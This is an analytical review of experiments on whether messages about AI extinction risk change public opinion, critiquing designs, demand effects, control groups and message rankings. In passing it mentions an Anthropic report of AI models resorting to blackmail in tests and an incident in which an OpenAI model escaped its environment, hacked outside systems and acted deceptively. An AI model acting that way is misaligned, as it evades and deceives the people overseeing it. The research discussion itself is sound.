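The answer options favoured that result. Participants could choose "less concerned", "no change", or one of three degrees of "more concerned", so somebody who ticked a box at random would have had a 60% chance of reporting more concern and a 20% chance of reporting less. Wilson scored the answers from −1 to 3, so random answers would average 1.0, and the actual average was 1.5. Only two participants chose "less concerned", so they clearly didn't answer at random, but there is no obvious baseline for judging either the 79% or the 1.5.

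The question is also hard to answer accurately. Participants had to remember how worried they were before reading and judge how much of any difference was due to the text. A person who was already very worried and agreed with the text might tick "much more concerned" to show agreement. Wilson's friends had another reason to be encouraging, because he had been talking to them about AI risk for months.

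Wilson did randomly assign people to the texts, so he could compare the texts with one another. A story about gradually losing control to AI scored highest on concern, at 1.88. The others were a summary of expert opinion (1.52), an analogy in which an eight-year-old must hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company (1.36), and an explanation of why an AI might pursue its goals too literally (1.24). With 25 people per text, differences of this size could easily arise by chance, as Wilson acknowledges.

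Wilson nevertheless reports that the texts had a "moderate impact" on concern, citing an effect size (Cohen's *f*) of 0.228. This statistic measures how much the four texts differed from one another, so it can't show how strongly reading any of them affected concern. It would have been zero if all four had made readers much more worried equally. The study had no group that read about something else, so a larger sample would not have fixed this problem, although Wilson names the small sample as the main limitation.

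### Were participants trying to help?

Some people may have added AI to their second list to be helpful, or because it now looked like the right answer.

There is good evidence that such demand effects are usually small in online surveys. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five well-known experiments in surveys with more than 12,000 participants. In one, participants read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some saw a version that stressed the group's right to free speech. Earlier research had found that this version makes readers more willing to allow the rally. Mummolo and Peterson told randomly chosen participants what result the researchers expected. If participants were trying to help the researchers, the free-speech version should have had a larger effect on those who knew the hypothesis. It did not, and the other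 experiments also showed no sign that participants were trying to produce the expected result.

The researchers then offered some participants a bonus of 25 cents for giving the expected answers. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the offer increased the effect by 14 points in one experiment and, less certainly, by 5 points in another. It made no detectable difference in samples from the survey company Qualtrics.

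Mummolo and Peterson also made a pessimistic estimate of demand effects. Participants who had guessed the purpose of one experiment without help seemed to respond about 6 points more to the next experiment than others did. That difference could be due to chance. If it was real and came entirely from a wish to help the researchers, demand effects would inflate a typical result by 2 or 3 points, since only about 38% of participants guessed correctly.

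Taking 3 points off the Observatory's 40% would leave 37%, a small change, but taking 3 points off the 6.8-point rise on the probability question would remove nearly half of it. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) induced demand effects by changing what participants believed the researchers wanted, and used the results to set bounds on how far such effects could distort 11 classic tasks. The bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. If people's estimates of extinction risk had a standard deviation of 20 points, also an assumed figure, that would be 2.6 points, close to the 3 points above.

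These numbers may be too low for the Observatory's surveys. In Mummolo and Peterson's experiments, people typically saw one version of a text and couldn't know what others saw. When they hadn't been told the hypothesis, only about a third could pick it from a short list. Mummolo and Peterson think this difficulty is one reason online experiments are robust to demand effects. They also cite the economist Daniel Zizzo's warning that participants may work out a study's aims from "the sequence of tasks". In a before-and-after study, that sequence makes the aim fairly obvious.

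Mummolo and Peterson's participants did not help the researchers even when they were told the hypothesis, which is a fair defense of the Observatory but a limited one, because many of them had not taken the hypothesis in. In the first two surveys, stating it explicitly increased the share who could identify it later by only 10 to 22 percentage points. A person who has just watched a film about AI, by contrast, probably remembers what it was about.

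Participants' wish to be helpful probably explains a small part of the 40% and perhaps a large part of the rise in probability. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson, concludes that good study design is normally enough to deal with the problem. Noah Wilson's pilot is the most vulnerable of these studies because he asked people outright whether his text had affected them.

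### Did it matter that they answered twice?

Researchers have often avoided asking the same question before and after a message because they feared people would stick to their first answer to seem consistent. If the Observatory's participants did this, the true effect was larger than 40%.

The fear that asking people the same question twice distorts the results seems exaggerated. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs in six studies. Those with repeated questions tended to give the same results as those that asked only once, but with much greater precision, because they compared each person's answer with that person's earlier one. A later project, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated six classic experiments in three samples, with 13,163 American adults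 in total, and also generally favored repeated questions.

This research supports the Observatory's decision to ask people beforehand, but not leaving out a control group. Without one, the result includes any shift caused by answering twice. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event, had no control group either.

The Observatory also had a particular reason to expect such a shift, because its first round of questions linked AI to extinction. Before seeing any media item, participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and in April 2023 they also rated their concern about it. Participants who had never made that connection would have learned of it from the questionnaire. When asked again to name three dangers, they could have written "AI" without having watched or read anything.

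The size of this effect is unknown. In the British polls in the previous section, the share of respondents naming AI was 8 points higher when they chose from a list than when they answered from memory. That gives a rough idea of how much a mention alone might matter, though the two polls are not strictly comparable.

### Were they only reminded?

A media item also brings AI to mind minutes before people list dangers. The open-ended question can't distinguish people who had never heard of the risk before from people like Dana, who already knew of it and only needed a reminder, so the 40% may include both.

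The probability and concern questions name AI both times, so people do not have to think of it themselves. The rises of 6.8 points in probability and 0.7 to 1.5 on the concern scale are therefore better evidence that the media items changed how people judged the risk. But these changes are modest, and demand effects could account for a fair part of them.

For the open question, subtracting 3 points from the 40% for participants trying to be helpful, 8 for the questionnaire's own mention of AI and a few more for random changes leaves a rough estimate of 25%. The media items therefore probably led about a quarter of participants to name AI when they otherwise would not have. The true figure could be well below that if the obvious purpose of the surveys made people unusually helpful.

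Two more groups of participants would help to show how many of that quarter learned something new. One group could watch a film about pupils using ChatGPT for homework, which would remind them of AI without mentioning extinction. If far fewer of them named AI than people who saw a film about extinction did, the extinction message must have done more than remind people of AI. The other group could watch a film about solar storms. If 40% of them then added solar storms to their lists, that would suggest almost any film about a danger could produce the Observatory's result.

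## What do experiments with a control group find?

In experiments with a control group, reading about AI extinction risk changes people's answers, but by less than the before-and-after studies suggested. People who read five headlines about the danger rated AI's ability to cause existential harm about a quarter of a point higher on a 1-to-5 scale than people who read none.

That figure comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The other experiments are smaller, and several have a different main subject, but they help show how much the choice of control group matters.

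### Five headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited all participants through Prolific and balanced the samples by ideology and gender. Nobody took part twice. They preregistered the experiments, recording their predictions before collecting data so that they could not make up predictions to fit the results.

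Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a few lines of opening text, presenting AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, and a third read about its benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style.

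People who read the extinction headlines rated AI's capability to cause existential harm 0.28 points higher than the control group did in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. An average rise of 0.28 points would result if 28 in 100 readers gave a rating one point higher and the rest gave the same rating.

It is less clear what those readers changed their minds about, because the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. A person who thinks AI could kill everyone but almost certainly won't has no good way to answer that. Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge that the question may have mixed up likelihood with impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened, each on a scale from 1 to 10. The third experiment included all three questions.

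The likelihood question is the best measure of agreement, but the main text of Hoes and Gilardi's article includes no estimate of how much the extinction headlines changed people's answers to that question about existential harm. They do report that people thought existential harms less likely than immediate ones. They also write that the headlines increased "awareness", but a capability rating doesn't measure awareness in the strict sense.

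### Why one result weakened after correction

In the third experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also measured capability on a scale from 1 to 10. The extinction headlines raised that rating by 0.31 points, with a P value of 0.04. This means if the headlines had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance in about 4% of such experiments. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05.

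That rule works badly for researchers who test many things at once. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, 24 of them in the third experiment. If the headlines had done nothing at all, and the 24 tests were independent of one another, the chance that at least one would look significant is

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71

A correction for multiple tests raises each P value to account for the number of tests. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each P value by that number, which would turn 0.04 into 0.96. Hoes and Gilardi used a milder method, since they report a corrected value of 0.25, but this is still well above 0.05. The two results on the 1–5 scale stayed below 0.05 after the same correction, with values of 0.00 and 0.01.

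The headlines may still have changed people's answers on the longer scale, despite the weaker result there. A difference of 0.31 with an uncorrected P value of 0.04 implies a 95% confidence interval from just above 0 to about 0.6. The scale spans nine points from bottom to top, so the interval runs from about 0% to 7% of its length. The difference of 0.25 on the shorter scale is 6% of that scale's length, which falls inside this interval, so both scales could have measured the same effect.

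### Do warnings about extinction distract from other harms?

Some critics, including Nature's editors in 2023, argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi call this the "distraction hypothesis". If it is right, people who have read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does.

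| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Capability (1–10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14, not significant |
| Impact (1–10) | not asked | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood (1–10) | not asked | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

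Only one of the seven results suggests distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower (corrected P = 0.051). The larger third experiment did not replicate this result. The measurements differed slightly, because participants rated one randomly chosen statement of each type in the second experiment and all of them in the third. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, probably too small to distinguish from no change.

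The rise of 0.18 in the first experiment is more informative. The extinction headlines were not about immediate harms, but they raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms about two-thirds as much as their ratings for existential harm. Part of the 0.28 rise for existential harm may therefore reflect a general impression that AI is powerful or dangerous, or a greater readiness to choose high numbers after reading bad news.

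These results are good evidence that a person who reads about extinction doesn't stop worrying about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence against the critics, many of whom are concerned with how newspapers and governments divide their time. A survey respondent can give both dangers the highest rating, but an editor who gives one more space has less for the other. The first two experiments also had participants rank the dangers, which forces a choice, but the article tests the distraction hypothesis only on ratings. Hoes words the finding cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

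### Fearful and hopeful articles

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student who posted the results online as Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three full articles. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe if someone misused it or people lost control of it. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

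The fearful article raised people's ratings of the risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 ("extremely low") to 7 ("extremely high"), the share who rated existential risk at 1 was a third as large among readers of the fearful article as in the control group, and the share who chose 7 was 9%, compared with 2%. If each group had about 300 people, the 95% confidence interval for that 7-percentage-point difference runs from about 3 to 11 points. The fearful article therefore probably pushed some people to the top of the scale, but about nine in ten of its readers chose a lower rating.

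Johanna also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support compared with the control group. Readers of the hopeful article were the most supportive on average, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance, so the result does not establish that hope wins more support for regulation than fear does.

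The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. The fearful and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. Whether they did so is unknown, and their answers may overstate how many did.

The effects of the articles can't be attributed to their tone, because the articles also gave readers different facts. The hopeful article described efforts to reduce the risk, which the fearful one left out. Barten pointed out more generally in a comment that with one article for each emotion, some other property of the articles could have caused the differences.

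To deal with this, Johanna asked participants what emotions they felt while reading, and found that those who felt more fear were more supportive of a pause. But only the choice of article was random. Someone who was already anxious about AI would probably find any of the articles frightening and would also be more likely to want a pause. A better design would use several articles for each tone, or give everyone the same facts but vary the wording.

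Johanna calls the work "highly imperfect" and says it was a first study, done in a single summer, that tested too many things without strong hypotheses. That makes the smaller differences hard to trust, for the same reasons that Hoes and Gilardi corrected their P values. The increase in risk ratings is more believable because all the measures of existential risk showed the same pattern.

### What should the control group read?

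Hoes and Gilardi's control group read nothing, while the extinction group spent time thinking about AI and saw five frightening headlines in a row, which gave them a good idea of what the researchers were interested in. The two groups therefore differed in more than what they knew about extinction. People can also abandon a survey because the reading bores them, which gives the control group less reason to leave. If the people who leave are mostly those who don't care about AI, the remaining readers will look more worried than the control group even if the text changed nobody's mind.

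Giving the control group an unrelated article removes some of these differences, because both groups then read for about the same time and can get equally bored. An article about AI that never mentions extinction removes more of them, because both groups are also thinking about AI. Hoes and Gilardi had a group like this, which read five headlines about AI's immediate harms. Comparing the extinction group with that group would show what effect a warning about extinction has beyond that of other bad news about AI.

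The choice can make a large difference, as a study on another subject shows. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as "the model thinks", affects readers' opinions, and found little or no effect. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, the researchers gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a New York Times article about Hinton's warnings, and an Anthropic report on tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

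The other 718 people read neutral explanations of either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which suggest films and products). Before and after reading, all participants answered questions about losing control of AI.

| What participants read | Change in agreement that people may lose control of AI (five-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Doomsday packet | −0.14 |
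| Language models, two versions | −0.29 and −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, two versions | −0.75 and −0.69 |

Agreement fell in every group, but it fell least among people who had read the warnings in the Doomsday packet. The researchers had used different statements the second time, and these were harder to agree with. For example, one statement beforehand was that it may become harder for people to override AI systems, while one afterwards was that people may no longer be able to turn them off. Without the other groups, the fall in agreement might have suggested that the packet had reassured people.

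The Doomsday packet raised agreement by about 0.2 points compared with people who read about language models, and by about 0.6 compared with people who read about recommendation systems. Both comparisons are valid, but they measure different effects. One of the texts on language models explained that nobody fully understands how these models work, which may have worried people a little, so the 0.2 is roughly the effect of adding an explicit warning to ordinary news about chatbots. The 0.6 is the warning's effect relative to reading about a technology that few people expect to take over the world.

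Both figures are my-own-arithmetic estimates rather than tests, and they have weaknesses.

Hou and colleagues tested only whether the Doomsday group changed between the two surveys and did not make either comparison. For loss of control, their result was inconclusive. They also excluded people who failed a reading test, which removed 3% of the Doomsday group but 16% of the group that read about language models, so the remaining groups may no longer have been alike.

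Hou and colleagues' firmest result comes from a question they worded the same way in both surveys, whether AI is good or bad for society. People were more negative after reading the Doomsday packet, and their answers fitted a real change over 147,000 times better than no change. The researchers also report that the packet made people less confident in safety testing, but those questions changed between the surveys, so that result needs the same comparison with the neutral groups.

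Giving the control group an unrelated text doesn't always hide the purpose of a study. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander had more than 3,000 of his readers each read one of five essays, chosen by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued that AI is a serious risk. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a computer simulation. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, concern about AI was about half a point higher after the reading than before it, on a 1-to-10 scale. Readers of the four AI essays also ended up significantly more concerned than readers of Carroll's.

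Alexander worried about demand effects, so he asked only half of his participants for their opinions beforehand. The two halves gave similar results. One commenter objected that people could still easily tell which essay was the control, and that those who had read an argument about AI risk might agree with it slightly more out of politeness. Alexander replied that some puzzled readers of Carroll's essay had asked what it had to do with AI risk. But such readers feel no pressure to agree that AI is dangerous, so his reply does not answer the objection. The commenter also wondered whether the result would hold for an experimenter "less beloved" by the participants.

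In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of three warnings about advanced technology or a control text. The control was a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk. Only 111 experts took part, about 28 for each text. Their answers on a five-point scale typically had a standard deviation of about 1.2, so a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points, twice the effect that Hoes and Gilardi found. Field also asked for the experts' opinions before they read the texts, which narrows the margin, but probably not enough to detect an effect that small.

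### A single sentence, a picture or a film

Very short messages seem to do little. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020, using a panel designed to represent the country. Everyone read a definition of AI, followed by a sentence saying that some people think AI "could spell the end of humanity", a sentence about its benefits, both sentences, or neither.

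Support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 2.41 among people who had read the warning and 2.50 among those who had read only the definition. The uncertainty interval for this difference runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a very slight rise, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The scale measures support for developing and funding AI, and a person can accept that AI might end humanity without supporting it less.

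The researchers also showed some participants pictures of a Terminator robot and of Ultron, the villain of a Marvel film. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw these pictures with the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among people who saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants with the sentence about benefits. This gap of about half a point overstates the warning's effect, because it is the largest among 16 combinations and compares the warning with a favorable message.

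On the website Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe an experiment testing a related complaint, that campaigners against autonomous weapons frighten the public by calling the weapons "killer robots". In a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, the phrase did not make people more opposed to the weapons. Before giving their opinions, half the participants answered questions about which science-fiction films and series they had seen, and the other half answered them afterwards. Being reminded of the films made no significant difference overall, though it seemed to increase opposition among the heaviest viewers of science fiction.

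This experiment reminded people of old films without showing them any, so it shows only that a reminder has little effect. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but they had chosen to watch it, and whatever drew them to stories about dangerous machines may also have shaped their opinions. The experiment also measured opinions about autonomous weapons, not extinction. Still, the result makes it less likely that a passing reference to *The Terminator* in a news report changes many minds.

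### How large are the effects?

The experiments used different scales, but one can compare them roughly by dividing each effect by the length of its scale.

| Experiment | What people read | Outcome | Effect | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, first | Five headlines | AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | 7% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, third | Five headlines | The same (1–5) | +0.25 | 6% |
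| Hoes and Gilardi, third | Five headlines | The same (1–10) | +0.31, not significant after correction | 3% |
| Hou and colleagues | Three excerpts, compared with texts on language models | Losing control of AI (five-point scale) | about +0.2 | 5% |
| Hou and colleagues | Three excerpts, compared with texts on recommendation systems | The same | about +0.6 | 14% |
| Slate Star Codex | One long essay | Concern about AI risk (1–10) | about +0.5, before and after | 6% |
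| Bingaman and colleagues | One sentence | Support for AI (0–4) | −0.09, not significant | 2% |

Most of the effects in these experiments are between 3% and 7% of the scale. In the Existential Risk Observatory's before-and-after surveys, concern rose by 7% to 15%. The lack of control groups in those surveys probably explains some of the gap. Other differences may also contribute, since participants read or watched a whole media item and rated their concern instead of AI's capability.

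Demand effects could account for part of even these smaller figures. If ratings on Hoes and Gilardi's five-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.2, like those of Field's experts, the effects of 0.28 and 0.25 points would be a little over 0.2 standard deviations. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth's bounds on demand effects averaged 0.13 standard deviations. Typical demand effects could therefore explain more than half of the result, but would not explain all of it.

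None of these experiments asked people to name possible causes of extinction from memory, so their results can't be used to check the Observatory's 40%. None tested a video either, although campaigners now put much of their effort into YouTube. The best available evidence on live talks is the Harvard survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which had no control group. The median estimate of the risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it.

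A campaign group could fill this gap fairly easily by showing 500 randomly chosen people a sponsored video about extinction and another 500 a different AI video by the same creator. The margin of error on the open question would be about 5 percentage points, small enough to detect an effect far below 40%.

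## Do messages about extinction persuade less than messages about jobs, children or recent incidents?

When people have to choose among short messages about the dangers of AI, they tend to rank human extinction last and jobs, children or the environment near the top. But extinction headlines and articles did change people's answers in the controlled experiments. The rankings alone don't support some campaigners' conclusion that warnings about extinction don't work, because a person can learn from a message even if they find another more compelling.

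*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case against extinction messages. It argues that campaigners should win public support for AI rules by talking about everyday harms. The paper comes from the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. Seismic worked with Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

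### A forced choice among 18 messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. They drew respondents from five online panels and weighted the answers to match the population. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

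The survey uses a forced-choice method called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answers 15 questions. For each question, they see four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and choose the most compelling and the least compelling. They see each message about three times in total.

The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as least compelling from the number of times they chose it as most compelling. Suppose 100 people answer a single question with these four messages:

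| Message about | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 5 | +40 |
| Children | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 60 | −50 |

The method has an advantage over asking people to rate each message out of ten, because many respondents would give every message an eight, which would reveal little about their preferences.

In the actual survey, jobs scored highest on average, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk was the lowest theme "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it came last or second-last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

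Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could noticeably lower the theme's average. This happened to mental health, where respondents disliked a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average would have been about zero, which means people chose the other two messages as most and least compelling about equally often. Three different extinction messages might also have scored better, though probably not as well as the jobs messages.

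### Why a message can come last and still work

Each question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores always add up to zero and some must be negative. If a warning about a trivial harm replaced the weapons message in the example, many people would choose that warning as the least compelling. The extinction message would then score higher even though it had persuaded nobody new.

The scores also don't measure how much any message achieves. Suppose a randomised experiment showed each message in the example to a separate group, and the jobs message led an extra 12 people in 100 to sign a petition, the children message 11, the weapons message 10 and the extinction message 9. The extinction message would be three-quarters as effective as the jobs message, but its score could still be −50, the same score it could get if it persuaded nobody. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include a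 control group that saw no message, so they can't distinguish these cases.

The ranking also doesn't measure awareness. Someone may rank an extinction message last because he finds it far-fetched, even though it is how he first heard of the risk, and give first place to a jobs message that told him nothing new.

People can also be wrong about which messages would motivate them, so a ranking based on their predictions can be the reverse of what a trial would find. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomised trial on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three cities, run with the British branch of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. People had said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, urgent messages that told people what to do worked better, as did pictures of floods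 close to home. The trial compared styles of climate message, so it can't show that messages about extinction would persuade more than messages about jobs.

Seismic's own focus groups give a reason to doubt the top of its ranking. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. A message about jobs could therefore win the forced choice but still produce few letters to politicians.

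Keeping messages short may also weaken those about extinction more than others. Almost everybody understands what it means to lose a job, whereas the case for extinction has several steps, including why an AI would have harmful goals and why people couldn't switch it off. The speaker at the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had about 13 minutes to make that case and another 35 to discuss it with an audience that had chosen to attend.

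### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail for three psychological reasons. They acknowledge that they are extending research from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that these reasons apply to AI.

Their first reason is that people avoid thoughts of death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, so people dismiss the reminders and hold more tightly to what they already believe. Trippenbach and colleagues even suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the extinction message.

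Their survey results don't fit this well. Weapons of mass destruction also kill people in large numbers, but messages about them did better than messages about inequality. Messages about children did very well, and focus-group participants discussing that theme repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides featured in news coverage of chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a success in raising public concern. They explain its success by saying that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That explanation implies that people will engage with mass death if they can picture it.

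Experiments on AI also count against the strong version of the theory, in which most people push the subject away. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines raised ratings of the danger, and Johanna's fearful article made readers more willing to seek information. A weaker version could still be true, because people who accept the extinction claim during a paid survey may avoid videos about it at home.

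The second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every six months grows about 1,000-fold in five years, but someone who expects the same absolute increase every six months would predict only 11-fold growth. Psychologists have found this mistake even among highly educated people. The same mistake could make a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself seem absurd.

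The mistake is real, but its role in this survey is doubtful. It mainly affects people's estimates of how soon very capable AI might arrive, and a person can think extinction possible without expecting it soon. It also has little bearing on whether people think someone could use AI to make a biological weapon. Researchers could test this by teaching half of a sample about exponential growth before showing everyone the same extinction message. If the lesson made no difference to how people responded, the mistake would probably not be the main obstacle.

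The third reason, the lack of a personal connection, has the best support. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* provides some evidence for this from a 2023 experiment with short stories about AI risks, which the researchers kept similar in length and tone. They concluded that vivid stories may be effective, particularly those that "put a human face to the risks".

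However, people seem to respond to harm to others as well as to themselves. Americans aged 65 and over were among the most responsive to messages about jobs, although many of them have retired, and people without children ranked the children theme second. An extinction message can also appeal to concern for others. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas 2026), a CNN report, describes parents who wonder whether AI could end humanity before their children grow up. A message in those words would belong under both "children" and "existential risk", so a campaigner doesn't have to choose between the themes.

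A simpler explanation is that many people think other problems deserve attention first. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 36% of those who disagreed and were asked why said other priorities mattered more, the most common theme. Many of them named climate change. These answers can't rule out fear of death, since people may not notice it in themselves. But a forced choice between extinction and jobs would produce the same ranking if people were reporting their priorities truthfully.

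### Company heads or a real incident?

Engagious, an American research firm, tested longer scripts on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in two rounds of focus groups, in July and August 2026. In its dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a script.

In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment, hacked outside systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and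 many were horrified. Catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation of the public response to suicides linked to chatbots, which is that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Such an example may also persuade people of more than the evidence supports. An AI that breaks into computers shows that one step towards losing control is possible, but a listener still needs reasons to believe that such an AI could kill everyone.

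The incident may not have caused the whole change. The second script also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, after which participants mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and other films. Engagious also replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber, which listeners had found weak, with one that AI is dehumanising. To isolate the effect of the incident, researchers would have to randomly assign people to two scripts that differed only in the passage about it.

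Small groups like these are good for finding out how people reason. Some conservative men worried that the United States would regulate itself while nothing restrained China, and one woman wondered who would regulate the regulators. A survey with fixed answers could easily have missed both objections. Participants also backed specific rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

The groups are much less useful for estimating how many people a message persuades. Engagious does not give the number of participants. In a group of ten liberals and ten conservatives, for example, a script might convince seven of the liberals and three of the conservatives, but a gap that large in either direction would turn up by chance about 18% of the time if politics made no difference. Group members also hear one another, so one confident speaker can sway several people, and a moderator can influence the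 discussion without meaning to.

The political split in the first round fits a larger pattern. YouGov found that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed. Liberals may have been more receptive to warnings from prominent people in those years, but YouGov's figures can't show why their opinions changed.

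Engagious doesn't name a client, but its scripts argue for AI safety rules, and it dismisses the opposing "techno-optimistic" script as full of weak arguments. If the same people wrote both scripts, they may have put less effort into the one they disagreed with.

### Later tests and who paid for them

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. The LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the lab measured people's willingness to act after they read about different harms from AI. On an index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

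This is better evidence against extinction messages than Seismic's ranking, because people read about the harms before the lab measured their willingness to act. But we can't tell from the index how much the messages differed in their effect on action. If the environmental text led an extra 5% of people to act and the index were proportional to that effect, the gap between first and last would be about 4 percentage points. The post also reports that more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but it does not break that figure down by harm. If the lab kept to its original plan of eight groups, each had about 430 people, and the signing rates of two groups would have needed to differ by more than about 6 points to be distinguishable from chance.

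The post argues for putting extinction second, but its details need some caution. It replaces one of Trippenbach and colleagues' three reasons with a different one, that extinction leaves no hero or victim. It also compares a London protest about extinction risk, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which drew over 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes much less effort than attending a protest, so the comparison shows little about which message persuades more.

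Environmental harms came first in the British trial but were not among Seismic's six themes, so the top-ranked theme depends partly on which ones researchers include. Timing also matters. Social Change Lab noticed more anger about child safety in the week when a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok peaked. Seismic's survey took place almost a year before warnings about extinction became major news in September 2026, so a repeat might produce a different order.

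Social Change Lab wanted to help campaigners turn public concern into action, according to its funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Its funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, and its founder worked with Extinction Rebellion, so a result that ranks environmental harms first suits some of its supporters. Preregistration limits the influence of such interests on the analysis, but not on which texts the researchers write. Seismic wants rules that would reduce extinction risk, so it has no obvious reason to want the extinction message to fail, but it had argued for everyday themes before it tested them.

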